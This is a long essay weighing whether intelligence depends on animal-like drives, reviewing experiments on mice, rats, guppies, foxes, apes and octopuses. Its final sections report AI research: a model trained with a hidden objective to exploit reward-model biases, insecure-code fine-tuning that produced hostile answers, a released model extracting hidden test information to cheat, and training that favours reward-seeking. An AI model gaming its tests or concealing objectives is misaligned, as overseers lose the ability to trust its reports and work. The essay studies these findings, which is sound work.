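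Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, trained these mice to find food in a T-shaped maze. With L-dopa, they did about as well as ordinary mice. To find out what the mice could learn without dopamine, the researchers gave some of them caffeine before training, which made them active despite the lack of dopamine. When the caffeine-treated mice received L-dopa on a later day, restoring their dopamine, their behaviour in the maze showed that they had learned where the food was (*Dopamine in the Brain*). Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

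Other studies support part of this conclusion. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) found that rats that had lost most of their dopamine still reacted normally to pleasant tastes and could learn new values for them. But some learning may need dopamine. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* reports that mice without dopamine regained the ability to learn an action that earns a reward after a virus restored dopamine signalling to one part of the brain.

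Testing the weak form would take an animal that learns while it wants nothing, and the caffeine experiment comes close. But the mice still liked food, so some outcomes were better for them than others, and the caffeine may have given them another motive to explore. The experiment therefore does not refute the weak form, though it makes it harder to argue that learning where food is requires the usual drive to seek it.

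The middle form fits this experiment less well than it fits the others. Without treatment, these mice do not eat enough to stay alive, yet in the same dopamine-free state they can learn where food is. If learning required an active pursuit of self-maintenance, they should have failed. A defender can reply that learning which way to turn is only a small part of intelligence. The experiment cannot show whether the mice could also plan without dopamine, because a mouse that does not seek food gives no sign of having a plan to reach it. The middle form therefore remains tenable for planning but is doubtful for this kind of learning.

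### The drives that the animals kept

Supporters of the constraint reading can point out that every animal in these experiments kept most of its drives, since changing one of an animal's hundred or so unlearned rewards and punishers leaves the rest. Intelligence might need a large set of drives without needing any particular one, so an animal that stays intelligent after losing one drive might not stay intelligent after losing them all.

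This reply makes the experiments much weaker evidence. If intelligence required the particular end that an experimenter removed, a successful removal would be very unlikely. But if intelligence can tolerate the loss of any single end, success might have, for illustration, a probability of 80% under constraint and 90% under contingency. Success would then lower belief in constraint only from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.90), or about 47%. Repeating the experiment with a different end each time would add little, because most of the results would also be likely under a constraint that tolerates one loss.

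Changing many ends in the same animal would be more informative. The infected mice lost some of their caution and, with it, their preference for company, and the mice without dopamine lost the ability to seek rewards more generally. Neither group had anything like a completely new set of ends.

The reply also makes the strong form less precise. A defender who accepts that an intelligent animal could do without its fear of predators, or could seek out a painful object, should specify which ends it does need, or how many. Otherwise almost no result could count against the strong form.

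### Whether a redirected reward system has a new end

Another reply is that the experimenters redirected a system that evolved to pursue food, mates and other useful things, rather than creating new ends. Warlow and colleagues examined the rats' brains for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. They found increased activity in parts of the reward system both in rats that had pursued sugar or cocaine and in rats that had pursued the shock rod.

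The laser also did not make the rats want everything it was paired with. Rats did not seek out a wooden block or a nearly identical rod that gave no shock, even when these were paired with the laser. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation works only when combined with something that already strongly affects the animal, whether pleasant or painful. When they paired the laser with a tone that predicted an unavoidable shock, the rats became more afraid of the tone.

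The same event can naturally attract or repel an animal. Nguyen and Berridge point out that rat pups less than ten days old learn to prefer an odour paired with an electric shock, but by 21 days they always learn to avoid such an odour. So the laser may have acted on a flexibility that rats already had.

One version of this reply is that the rats' final goal was the stimulation, and the rod was only a means to it. This reasonably describes the remote-controlled rats, which turned left or right to earn the next pulse, but it fits the shock-rod rats less well. Only 7 of the 29 rats that Warlow and colleagues tested would work hard for the laser alone. In the later experiment about 60% did, but the others were attracted to the rod almost as strongly as those rats were. Any rat could also have had the laser without the shock by staying within 2 cm of the rod and not touching it, but Nguyen and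 Berridge report that none did.

Whether something is a final goal does not depend on which part of the brain pursues it, so an animal can pursue a new final goal using the same circuits that served its old ones. Heylighen, although he rejects orthogonality, defines values as systematic preferences, meaning criteria for consistently choosing some options over others. By that standard, a rat that reliably chooses cocaine over sugar because of laser stimulation has acquired a new value.

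It is less clear whether the rats had a new goal that they could plan for. Climbing over the block suggests that they did, at least in a simple way, because the rod still attracted them when they could not easily see it. But the experiments in which salt-deprived rats failed to act show that a new attraction does not always guide an animal's choices. The shock-rod experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an animal's ends can change than that all of its intelligence would serve a new end.

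Even if every new goal must depend on the evolved reward system, this supports only the weak form, since a paperclip maker would also need some mechanism that makes certain outcomes worth pursuing. Defending the middle or strong form would require showing that the mechanism works only when directed at survival or other animal goals.

The wanting mechanism may differ between goals. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, affected how much water animals drank but did not reduce their appetite for salt.

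### Changes that are brief or would be fatal

Most of the changes did not last. The shock-rod rats largely stopped touching the rod when the laser was off, the salt lever attracted rats much less once they recovered, and the remote-controlled rats behaved normally without their backpacks. The parasite's effect may last longer. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that mice remained unafraid of cat urine even after their bodies had cleared most of the parasites.

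A brief change in what an animal wants can still be evidence against constraint. If intelligence cannot exist without a certain goal, it cannot exist without that goal even for 20 minutes. A short test may miss a slow decline in ability, but it can show that the ability does not disappear as soon as the goal does.

Supporters of the constraint reading can also argue that many of these animals would soon die in the wild. A mouse that approaches predators is likely to be eaten, and a mouse without dopamine starves unless treated. But the contingency reading predicts these deaths. Laboratories are useful here because they can keep alive animals that natural selection would have removed.

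A better version of the reply is that an animal might need hunger, fear and curiosity for its brain to develop and for it to learn about the world, even if it could later use its intelligence without some of them. All the rats had grown up with ordinary drives before the experimenters changed what they wanted. The mice without dopamine had a defect from birth, but they survived to be tested only because L-dopa had restored their drive to eat. Inherited differences in motive would be a better test, because they can affect an animal throughout its development.

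## Breeding, species differences and ends that no longer serve fitness

If intelligence and motive depend on each other, we might expect breeding animals for one to alter the other, and species with different wants to differ in how well they think. Breeders have tried selecting for each, and we can also compare species that evolved different wants.

### Rats that were good at one maze

Starting in the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon ran rats through a maze of 17 T-shaped junctions and counted their wrong turns. He bred the rats that made the fewest errors with one another, and did the same with those that made the most. After seven generations, the scores of the two lines, which psychologists call "maze-bright" and "maze-dull", hardly overlapped. Some critics suspected that the experimenters' expectations had influenced the rats. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* replies that machinery ran the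 maze, so nobody handled the animals during a test, and that the gap between the lines was far larger than any that expectations have produced.

It is less clear what Tryon had bred. In 1949 L. V. Searle compared the two lines on about thirty measures and found no evidence that they differed in general learning ability. The bright rats had a stronger drive for food, were less motivated to escape from water, and were timid in open spaces. The dull rats were less interested in food and were afraid of mechanical equipment. Tryon's maze was full of machinery and rewarded rats with food, so it suited the bright line's motives.

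Later experiments reversed the ranking. In *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task* (1969), Markowitz and Sorrells trained 25 descendants of Tryon's rats to avoid a shock by running to a lit compartment, then to a dark one, and so on through three reversals. The "dull" rats needed about 93 trials to master each problem, and the "bright" ones 119. Markowitz and Sorrells also cite evidence that timidity or emotionality may explain part of what psychologists had called maze brightness.

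Motive does not explain everything, however. Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, replaced the shock with food. If the dull line cared less about food, it should have done worse, but it beat the other line by more than before, and the two lines' scores did not overlap. The rats weighed only 80 to 85% of what they would have with unlimited food, and this hunger may have evened out their appetites. The lines also seem to use different cues. The dull rats did better when the cue was light or darkness, but neither line had an advantage when the rats had to learn to turn left or right.

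Edward Tolman also used Tryon's rats in 1946, to test whether they would take a shortcut to food when he blocked their usual route. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reports that about as many dull rats as bright ones took it. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because rats and other subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the 47 experiments the paper reviewed.

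Tryon had therefore bred a mixture of appetites, fears and preferred cues that happened to suit his maze. His rats cannot show whether intelligence and motive change together, because their general intelligence seems to have barely changed. But they do show that breeding animals by their test scores can select for traits other than intelligence. For example, an experimenter who bred from the pheasants that solved food puzzles might get pheasants that were keener on food but no more intelligent.

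### Mice that froze less

The same difficulty affects a recent experiment with mice. In *Selection of Mice for Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution*, Perepelkina and Poletaeva (2022) put each mouse in the brightly lit half of a box, with an underpass to the dark half, which mice prefer. They then blocked the underpass with a plug that a mouse could pull out or push aside. To solve the problem, the mouse had to realise that the passage was still there. For five generations they bred one line from mice that got through quickly and another from mice that failed to get through within four minutes.

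The successful line also became less fearful. The experimenters put hungry mice in an unfamiliar arena with cheese, which the mice had never eaten. Fifth-generation mice from the successful line ate more of the cheese and froze less often, 1.5 times on average compared with 6.7 in the unsuccessful line and 5.2 in unselected mice.

Most of the unsuccessful mice also pawed and nosed at the plug, so Perepelkina and Poletaeva infer that both lines understood that the passage was there. They suggest that the lines differed in carrying out the solution, and perhaps in persistence. If so, selection had again changed how the mice behaved under stress at least as much as what they could work out, and the result does not establish that reasoning and courage are linked. The change also may not last, because in earlier work, mice bred for success at a different reasoning problem lost their advantage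 in later generations.

### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size rather than for test scores. The resulting large-brained fish had fewer young. In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) then compared the temperament of lines whose relative brain size differed by 9%. They put 72 fish, one at a time, in a round white arena 22 cm across and filmed them for 15 minutes. A frightened guppy circles quickly along the wall. The large-brained fish slowed down and began to wander sooner than the small-brained fish. The large-brained females, but not the males, also spent more time in the exposed centre.

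After half an hour in a small beaker under bright light, large-brained fish also had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their bodies than small-brained fish, although their levels were similar at rest. The lines did equally well in tests of sprinting and endurance, which suggests that the slower swimming was not due to weakness. The large-brained fish were less likely to eat a new kind of food, so they were not more adventurous in every way.

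Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that better cognition leads to a calmer temperament, because a fish with a larger brain needs less time to judge whether a strange place is dangerous. Calmness could also raise a fish's test score without the fish being cleverer, because a calm fish in an unfamiliar tank can attend to the problem in front of it. Or some of the same genes may affect brain growth and stress hormones separately.

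These alternatives matter because biologists dispute whether the large-brained fish are cleverer. The first evidence was that large-brained females did better at a numerical learning task. Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that this showed that large brains lead to better cognition, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Later results are mixed. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* reports that large-brained males got faster at finding a female in a maze over two weeks, and improved more than small-brained males. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* found no such effect in 96 females, although the lines by then differed in relative brain size by about 15%.

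When van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues showed guppies a model predator, the large-brained females spent less time inspecting it, and inspection is risky for a guppy. Larger brains therefore went with less fear of an empty arena but more caution near a predator, so "bolder" is also too simple a description of the change. Fear seems to have become more selective in these fish without becoming weaker overall, as we would expect if their drives stayed the same and they became better at judging when to act on them.

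A narrower kind of breeding may change cognition without changing temperament. Triki and colleagues found that breeding guppies for the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, changed their executive functions, the control processes an animal uses to pursue a goal. But according to *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy*, previous results suggest that the same kind of selection left boldness unchanged. If both findings hold, the link between cognition and temperament in the first set of guppies depended on which parts of the brain grew.

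### Foxes that lost their fear of people

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing those that reacted most calmly to people. The breeding changed the foxes' hormones as well as their behaviour towards humans. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that after 12 generations the tame foxes had little more than half as much stress hormone in their blood as ordinary farm foxes, and that the level had halved again by about the 30th generation.

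Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) tested whether this selection on motive had affected cognition. They hid food in one of two places, and a person looked and pointed at the right one. Tame fox kits used these gestures as skilfully as dog puppies, and more skilfully than kits from a line not bred for tameness. No one had selected either line for following gestures. Hare and colleagues concluded that the skill was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression.

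This could mean that the foxes gained an ability or that they lost an obstacle to using one. A kit that is afraid of a person has to watch for danger and may not notice where the person is pointing. Foxes could already have been good at reading other animals' movements, and only needed to become calm enough to read people's. Or tame kits may have learned more about people because they approached them from an early age. In either case, the foxes' capacity for learning need not have changed. To show that it had, experimenters would have to find that tame foxes also did better at problems that did not involve people and where fear of people could not interfere.

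The foxes are more useful for judging whether intelligence needs fear, because they are perhaps the closest that breeders have come to removing it. They lost most of their fear of humans, a large predator, and their stress hormones fell to about a quarter of the usual level, without any sign that they did worse on this test. But the test was simple, and a tame fox can still be frightened of other things.

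### Dogs that stalk sheep

A hunting wolf stalks, chases, bites, kills and eats its prey. The biologists Raymond and Lorna Coppinger described how dog breeders have strengthened some parts of this sequence and weakened others. A border collie stares at a sheep, creeps towards it and chases it, but seldom bites hard and does not go on to kill it. Dogs that guard flocks hardly stalk at all.

A wolf stalks mainly to get food. A collie gets its food from a bowl and will still work sheep for hours, so stalking appears to have become something it wants to do for its own sake. It has to adjust its path as the flock turns, so it isn't just repeating a fixed movement. Collies are also among the best learners of any dogs. John Pilley and Alliston Reid (2011) taught a collie named Chaser the names of 1,022 objects.

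A means can therefore become an end within a few centuries of breeding, while the animal remains capable of difficult learning. People had changed which ends selection favoured, but the collie's ends still served its fitness. Shepherds fed the dogs that worked well and bred from them, so a dog that loved to chase sheep but didn't kill them had more puppies.

### Why differences do not show what is necessary

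All these experiments measure how differences in one trait correlate with differences in another. Sauce and Matzel (2013), in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, explain why such correlations don't show what a trait requires. Scurvy has two necessary causes, a diet without vitamin C and a mutation that prevents the body from making the vitamin. Every human has the mutation, so only diet explains why some people get scurvy and others don't. Comparing patients with healthy people would therefore show no effect of the mutation, although nobody would get scurvy without it.

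Drives could be necessary for intelligence in the same way. Every rat, guppy and fox in these experiments had some hunger and some fear. If thinking requires a minimum amount of each, breeders could vary drives above that minimum without affecting intelligence, and would wrongly conclude that the two were independent. The guppies bred for a larger telencephalon are therefore weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because a change in cognition without a change in boldness is compatible with every form of constraint.

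A correlation would not establish constraint either. If cleverer mice are always braver, the same genes may affect both traits in mice but not in other species, just as shared colour thresholds link the eyespots of some butterflies but not others. The near-total loss of a drive would be better evidence, but breeders have come close only with the tame foxes' fear of people, not with hunger.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

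Evolution has been changing motives for longer than breeders have. Chimpanzees and bonobos diverged from a common ancestor about two million years ago and now treat strangers of their own species very differently. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) combined decades of field records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees (observed, inferred or suspected), or about eight per community, and one suspected killing by bonobos, although researchers have watched bonobos for less time.

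Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) followed individual male bonobos and chimpanzees and found that the bonobos were aggressive towards other males nearly three times as often, despite their species' reputation for gentleness. Chimpanzees more often attacked in coalitions, which makes fights more dangerous. The two species therefore differ more in whom they fight and how dangerous their fights are than in whether they compete.

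Bonobos and chimpanzees are much more alike in ability. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) gave 34 bonobos and 106 chimpanzees 16 tasks, grouped into six scales. The species did not differ significantly in tracking hidden objects, judging quantities, learning from a demonstration or communicating. Chimpanzees scored about 65% on tools and physical causes, and bonobos about 51%. Bonobos scored about 53% on theory of mind, and chimpanzees about 40%. Theory of mind here meant following a person's gaze and working out what the person was trying to do.

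Herrmann and colleagues connect these differences to life in the wild, where chimpanzees use many tools to get food and bonobos are shyer and more tolerant. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* cautions that the scores may reflect each species' attention and motivation rather than its ability, since some bonobos in laboratories have used tools as well as chimpanzees or better. If so, the two species are even closer in intelligence than the scores suggest, and different motives produced part of the apparent difference in skill.

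An ape can therefore be intelligent without lethal hostility to its neighbours. The comparison of chimpanzees and bonobos goes further than that of male and female elephants, because it covers whole species and a more violent form of competition. But chimpanzees and bonobos still share most ends. Both want food, sex, rank and the company of their group, and mothers of both species care for their young for years. Ravens, whose line separated from that of apes more than 300 million years ago, did about as well as great apes on a similar set of tasks, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They live very differently from apes, but they too feed, mate, avoid predators and raise young.

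### The octopus that stops eating

Octopuses are intelligent but lack much of what is on this list. Most live alone except when mating, although divers have found a few sites where several live close together. They form no lasting pairs, and no adult feeds or teaches the young after they hatch. So intelligence does not require attachment to a group or a long childhood, and a version of the strong form that included either would be false.

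A female octopus also eats little or nothing after laying her eggs, giving up one of the most basic animal ends. She guards and cleans the eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, two small organs near the brain, from brooding females. They abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived much longer. A hormonal signal, not weakness, had suppressed their appetite while their bodies still needed food.

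This is awkward for the middle form, which requires self-maintenance. If a brooding octopus could still learn and solve problems as well as before, she would be an intelligent animal that no longer tried to feed herself. A defender could answer that she still protects herself from attack, and that guarding eggs may need little thought. Selection easily explains her behaviour, because she breeds only once, and after laying her eggs, her survival matters to her fitness only while they need her.

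These species differ considerably in their ends at similar levels of ability. The drives to socialise, attack strangers, care for young and even eat can be strong in one intelligent animal and weak or absent in another. But animals with each of these combinations left descendants, and none resembles the hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

### Beetles and beer bottles

Some animals pursue things that do nothing for their fitness, because selection has not yet adapted them to a change in their surroundings. In Western Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles. The bottles were shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base, much like a female's wing cases. Ants were biting one male that had not let go of its bottle. A discarded wine bottle of a different brown, without bumps, attracted no beetles.

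Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. A cue that used to lead animals to something useful now leads them to something useless or harmful, usually because people have changed their surroundings. A male beetle could reliably recognize a female by looking for something large, brown, shiny and bumpy until people started leaving bottles with the same features along roads.

Humans, the most intelligent animals, provide the best evidence against the view that more intelligent animals notice when their ends have stopped serving fitness. A defender of constraint could hold that view and discount the evidence from beetles, which are not known for planning.

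### Why people have small families

*Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes a typical fertility decline as a fall from an average of more than five children per mother to fewer than three. In most of Europe this began in the later nineteenth century, while living standards were rising. That is puzzling, since animals usually have more young when they have more resources. Richer people did have more children in many small-scale societies, although *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* stresses that this was far from universal. By contrast, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that in a group of Chilean women past childbearing age, those in a higher social position had fewer children.

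Small families could still serve fitness if having fewer children gave parents at least as many grandchildren. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers have made this argument. Parents with two children can spend more on each child's education, and those children may do better in life. But the gain has to be large. A couple with four children who each have two children will have eight grandchildren. A couple with two children will have as many only if each child has four.

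Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested this with records of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. People from smaller families did better socially and economically, and the advantage lasted for up to four generations, especially in families that were already well off. But it did not lead to more descendants, and those who had fewer children also had fewer grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

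These results come from one wealthy country in a peaceful century, and inherited wealth might matter more to survival in a famine or a war. A 2025 review, *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, still presents both positions. But the Swedish study counted descendants directly, so it is good evidence that limiting family size there reduced fitness.

One explanation is that human motives have not adapted to contraception. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* summarises this view, on which selection never shaped people to choose the best number of children, because sex reliably produced children. Status and wealth probably correlated with fitness too. People who now pursue sex, status and wealth skilfully, with reliable contraception and a long education, can satisfy their drives and leave few descendants. Their intelligence helps them get what they want, including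 sex without pregnancy, but it does not correct the mismatch between their motives and fitness.

### A tie to fitness and a tie to drives

Small families and beetles that try to mate with beer bottles show that an animal's ends need not serve its fitness in the conditions in which it now lives. A careful defender of constraint can accept this. In its strong form, the constraint view is that intelligence requires ends like those of living things, and such ends can misfire. The beetle on the bottle is still trying to mate. Contraception stops a drive from having its old effect but doesn't remove the drive. A couple who decide to have one child still want affection, safety and the respect of other people, and they may care about that child more than anything else.

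Human fertility has not been low for long enough to show whether selection will weaken the ends that keep it low while leaving intelligence intact. If people with a stronger inherited wish for children had 10% more of them, the ratio of such people to the rest would double in ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about seven generations. Europe's fertility decline began only about six generations ago. Even if that wish became more common, people would still have their other motives, such as hunger, fear of injury and fondness for company.

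## Evidence from AI systems, which natural selection did not build

Tame foxes, brooding octopuses and people with small families all keep most of the drives that natural selection gave their ancestors. Engineers, by contrast, choose what to reward in an AI system, and it can do well in training without feeding itself, fleeing predators or reproducing. If such a system becomes capable while pursuing goals unlike an animal's, that counts against the middle and strong forms of constraint.

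AI systems also allow experiments that are impossible with animals. A researcher can copy a trained system exactly, change one copy and compare the two, or save versions from early and late in training and test them side by side.

### How training sets behaviour

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and a program or a person scores the results. A learning rule then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a high score, or reward, more likely. Heylighen compares this to evolution because successful responses spread and unsuccessful ones die out.

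Developers first train a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word in billions of passages that people wrote. The learning rule adjusts the model's weights to make its predictions more accurate. The model gets most of its knowledge this way, because people could never rate enough answers to teach it so many facts. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, using either people's ratings of the model's answers or automatic checks, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests.

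A trained system may pursue something other than its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It acquired a goal that had only correlated with the reward, much as animals have drives that correlated with fitness.

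### One way of learning, many goals

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, shows that a single learning method can serve many goals. The system learns a model of its surroundings that predicts the outcome and reward of each action. It then practises on the situations it predicts. One part estimates how good each situation is, and another learns to choose actions that lead to better ones.

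Hafner and colleagues applied DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated bodies, and finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft. They used the same algorithm and settings throughout and changed the task and its reward. DreamerV3 generally outperformed methods that experts had designed for particular kinds of task, and it was the first to find diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human players.

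Hafner and colleagues used the same learning method for every task but trained a new network for each one. The method's capability therefore did not depend on one favoured goal, but they did not replace the goal of a network that was already trained. The tasks are also a poor sample of all possible goals, because people designed them to be learnable.

One experiment by Hafner and colleagues bears on Heylighen's claim that an intelligent system cannot keep its knowledge apart from its values. They removed different learning signals in turn and found that performance depended mostly on the agent learning to reconstruct what it observed, and less on it learning to predict reward. Most of the agent's useful knowledge of the world came from a signal that did not involve its goal. The goal still affected where the agent went, and so what it could observe.

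The Minecraft reward also included a penalty for each lost heart, the game's unit of health. A defender of the middle form could call this a built-in concern for self-maintenance, but the penalty was only a hundredth of the reward for reaching a milestone. DreamerV3 also learned many tasks with simulated bodies that involve no injury or death.

### Why some rewards work better than others

Training AI to play Minecraft also provides an argument against orthogonality. An untrained agent that acts at random will almost never find a diamond, so a reward for diamonds alone would give it almost nothing to learn from. Hafner and colleagues instead rewarded twelve milestones, from collecting a log to obtaining the diamond.

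Suppose a beginner has a 1 in 10 chance of stumbling on each of the twelve milestones once it has reached the one before. It will reach all twelve by luck in about one game out of 10^12. If it is rewarded at every milestone and can reliably repeat a step after succeeding once, it needs about ten games per milestone, or 120 in total. Real learning is slower, but the difference is still enormous.

Reinforcement learning therefore favors some goals over others. An agent rewarded for exploring and gathering materials is more likely to beat the game than one rewarded only for beating it. Developers will tend to use the rewards that work, and the resulting systems may continue to explore and gather as ends in themselves. Natural selection similarly produced hunger in animals rather than a desire for descendants.

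This is a serious objection to the likelihood version of orthogonality, but a weaker one to the possibility version. The milestones helped because they led step by step to diamonds. Someone who wanted a paperclip maker could similarly reward it for finding wire, then for bending it, and so on. The fact that some goals are hard to train for directly doesn't mean that no capable agent could have them.

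### Changing the ends of a language model

DreamerV3 is narrower than a language model, which can discuss law, write programs and plan a journey. Researchers have also changed what language models pursue, usually to study how such changes could go wrong.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden objective. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the programs that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that were described in the documents but left out of this later training. It seemed to have acquired a general objective of getting high scores from these programs, rather than a set of separate habits.

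Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three worked it out. The fourth, which did not, had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The experiment tested the investigators rather than the model's ability, so it gives only indirect evidence about capability. The model still answered ordinary requests and could apply what it had read about the biases to new cases, so the new objective had at least not stopped it from using its knowledge.

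Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained the OpenAI model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Another copy, trained on similar code in conversations where the user had asked for insecure examples for a class, did not change in this way. The change seems to have depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

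The 20% includes only coherent answers, and the model could still write programs, although most were now insecure. Its behavior therefore changed a great deal while it kept many of its abilities. However, a model could still give coherent answers after a moderate loss of ability.

This experiment also shows that a language model's ends are linked to one another. If researchers could change each end separately, training on insecure code would have affected only code. Good conduct can also spread through these links. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. According to OpenAI, the models improved on dozens of tests of good conduct, including in areas outside their training. These links among ends would support constraint only if intelligence itself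 favoured one set of ends over the other, but in both cases the direction of change depended on the training.

### What cheating reveals about goals

Released models also differ in how they behave. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

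Such comparisons depend on what an evaluator counts as cheating and how much of it the evaluator can detect. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts any action that goes beyond the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another language model to search records of the agent's actions for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model can miss some cases.

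These rates measure a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act in certain situations, but they do not reveal its final goals. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives two examples. A game-playing agent exploited its reward by steering its boat in circles, which earned more points, although it had no concept of reward. A language model that does seek reward might see a way to fake a passing test but do the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the fake. A model that evaluators rarely catch cheating could therefore be honest, or it could be pursuing approval carefully.

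### Knowledge and values from the same text

Heylighen draws the opposite conclusion, that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. Human writing contains values as well as facts, so a model that learns to continue it learns both. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen argues that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

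He is right that language models learn knowledge and values together. But the values come from the text, and the same method would produce different values from different text. Human writing includes crime novels, propaganda and the speeches of tyrants. A model has to learn how a murderer might talk in order to continue a murderer's speech, so it learns many sets of values. Its later training affects which of them guide its answers. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to bring out a different set in a model already trained on an immense amount of human writing.

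Heylighen does not expect the values a model absorbs to include a drive to survive, because developers and users select AI for usefulness and not for the ability to survive. He says that if a data centre lost power, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore the power.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for values that appear as language models become more capable. They had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale of preference. This works only if the choices are consistent, because no scale can fit a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The choices of more capable models fitted a single scale better, and their scales were more alike.

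Greater consistency is compatible with orthogonality, since a competent paperclip maker would also have consistent preferences. The growing similarity matters more, because if intelligence itself caused it, highly capable systems would tend to have similar ends, and the likelihood version of orthogonality would be hard to defend.

Critics doubt that such surveys measure stable values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that models' answers change with the format of the question, and that models forced to choose between two options can appear to have a preference they would not show if offered a neutral option. Even if the preferences are real, more capable models could agree more closely because they learn more accurately from much the same text, which would not show that capability requires those values. To find out whether capability makes values more alike,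 researchers would need to compare capable models that learned from very different texts.

### Training as a filter

AI systems have escaped natural selection, but not selection of every kind. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning changes a model's traits according to the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

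change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. Cov(ω, s) is their covariance, which is positive if training makes answers with more of the trait more likely. The last term is the average effect of changes in s itself. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

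Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that each come with a person's suggested answer. Half of the model's answers follow the suggestion, and 75% of those are correct, compared with 25% of the rest. A training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of incorrect ones by 0.8. The average factor is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1 for answers that follow the suggestion and 0.9 for the rest. The covariance between following the suggestion and this factor is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so the share of answers that follow the suggestion rises from 50% to 55%, although the reward depended only on being correct.

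Soubki and colleagues use the term hitchhiking for a trait that spreads by accompanying something that earns reward. They found it when they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with suggested answers. If the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. In a simpler simulation, a trait could not spread if no answer showed it at the start, just as natural selection cannot favour a variant that does not exist.

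Training may also favour certain ends because they are useful in many tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 1% of the training, but working out what the grader rewards may help in all of it. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis, based on a toy model in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

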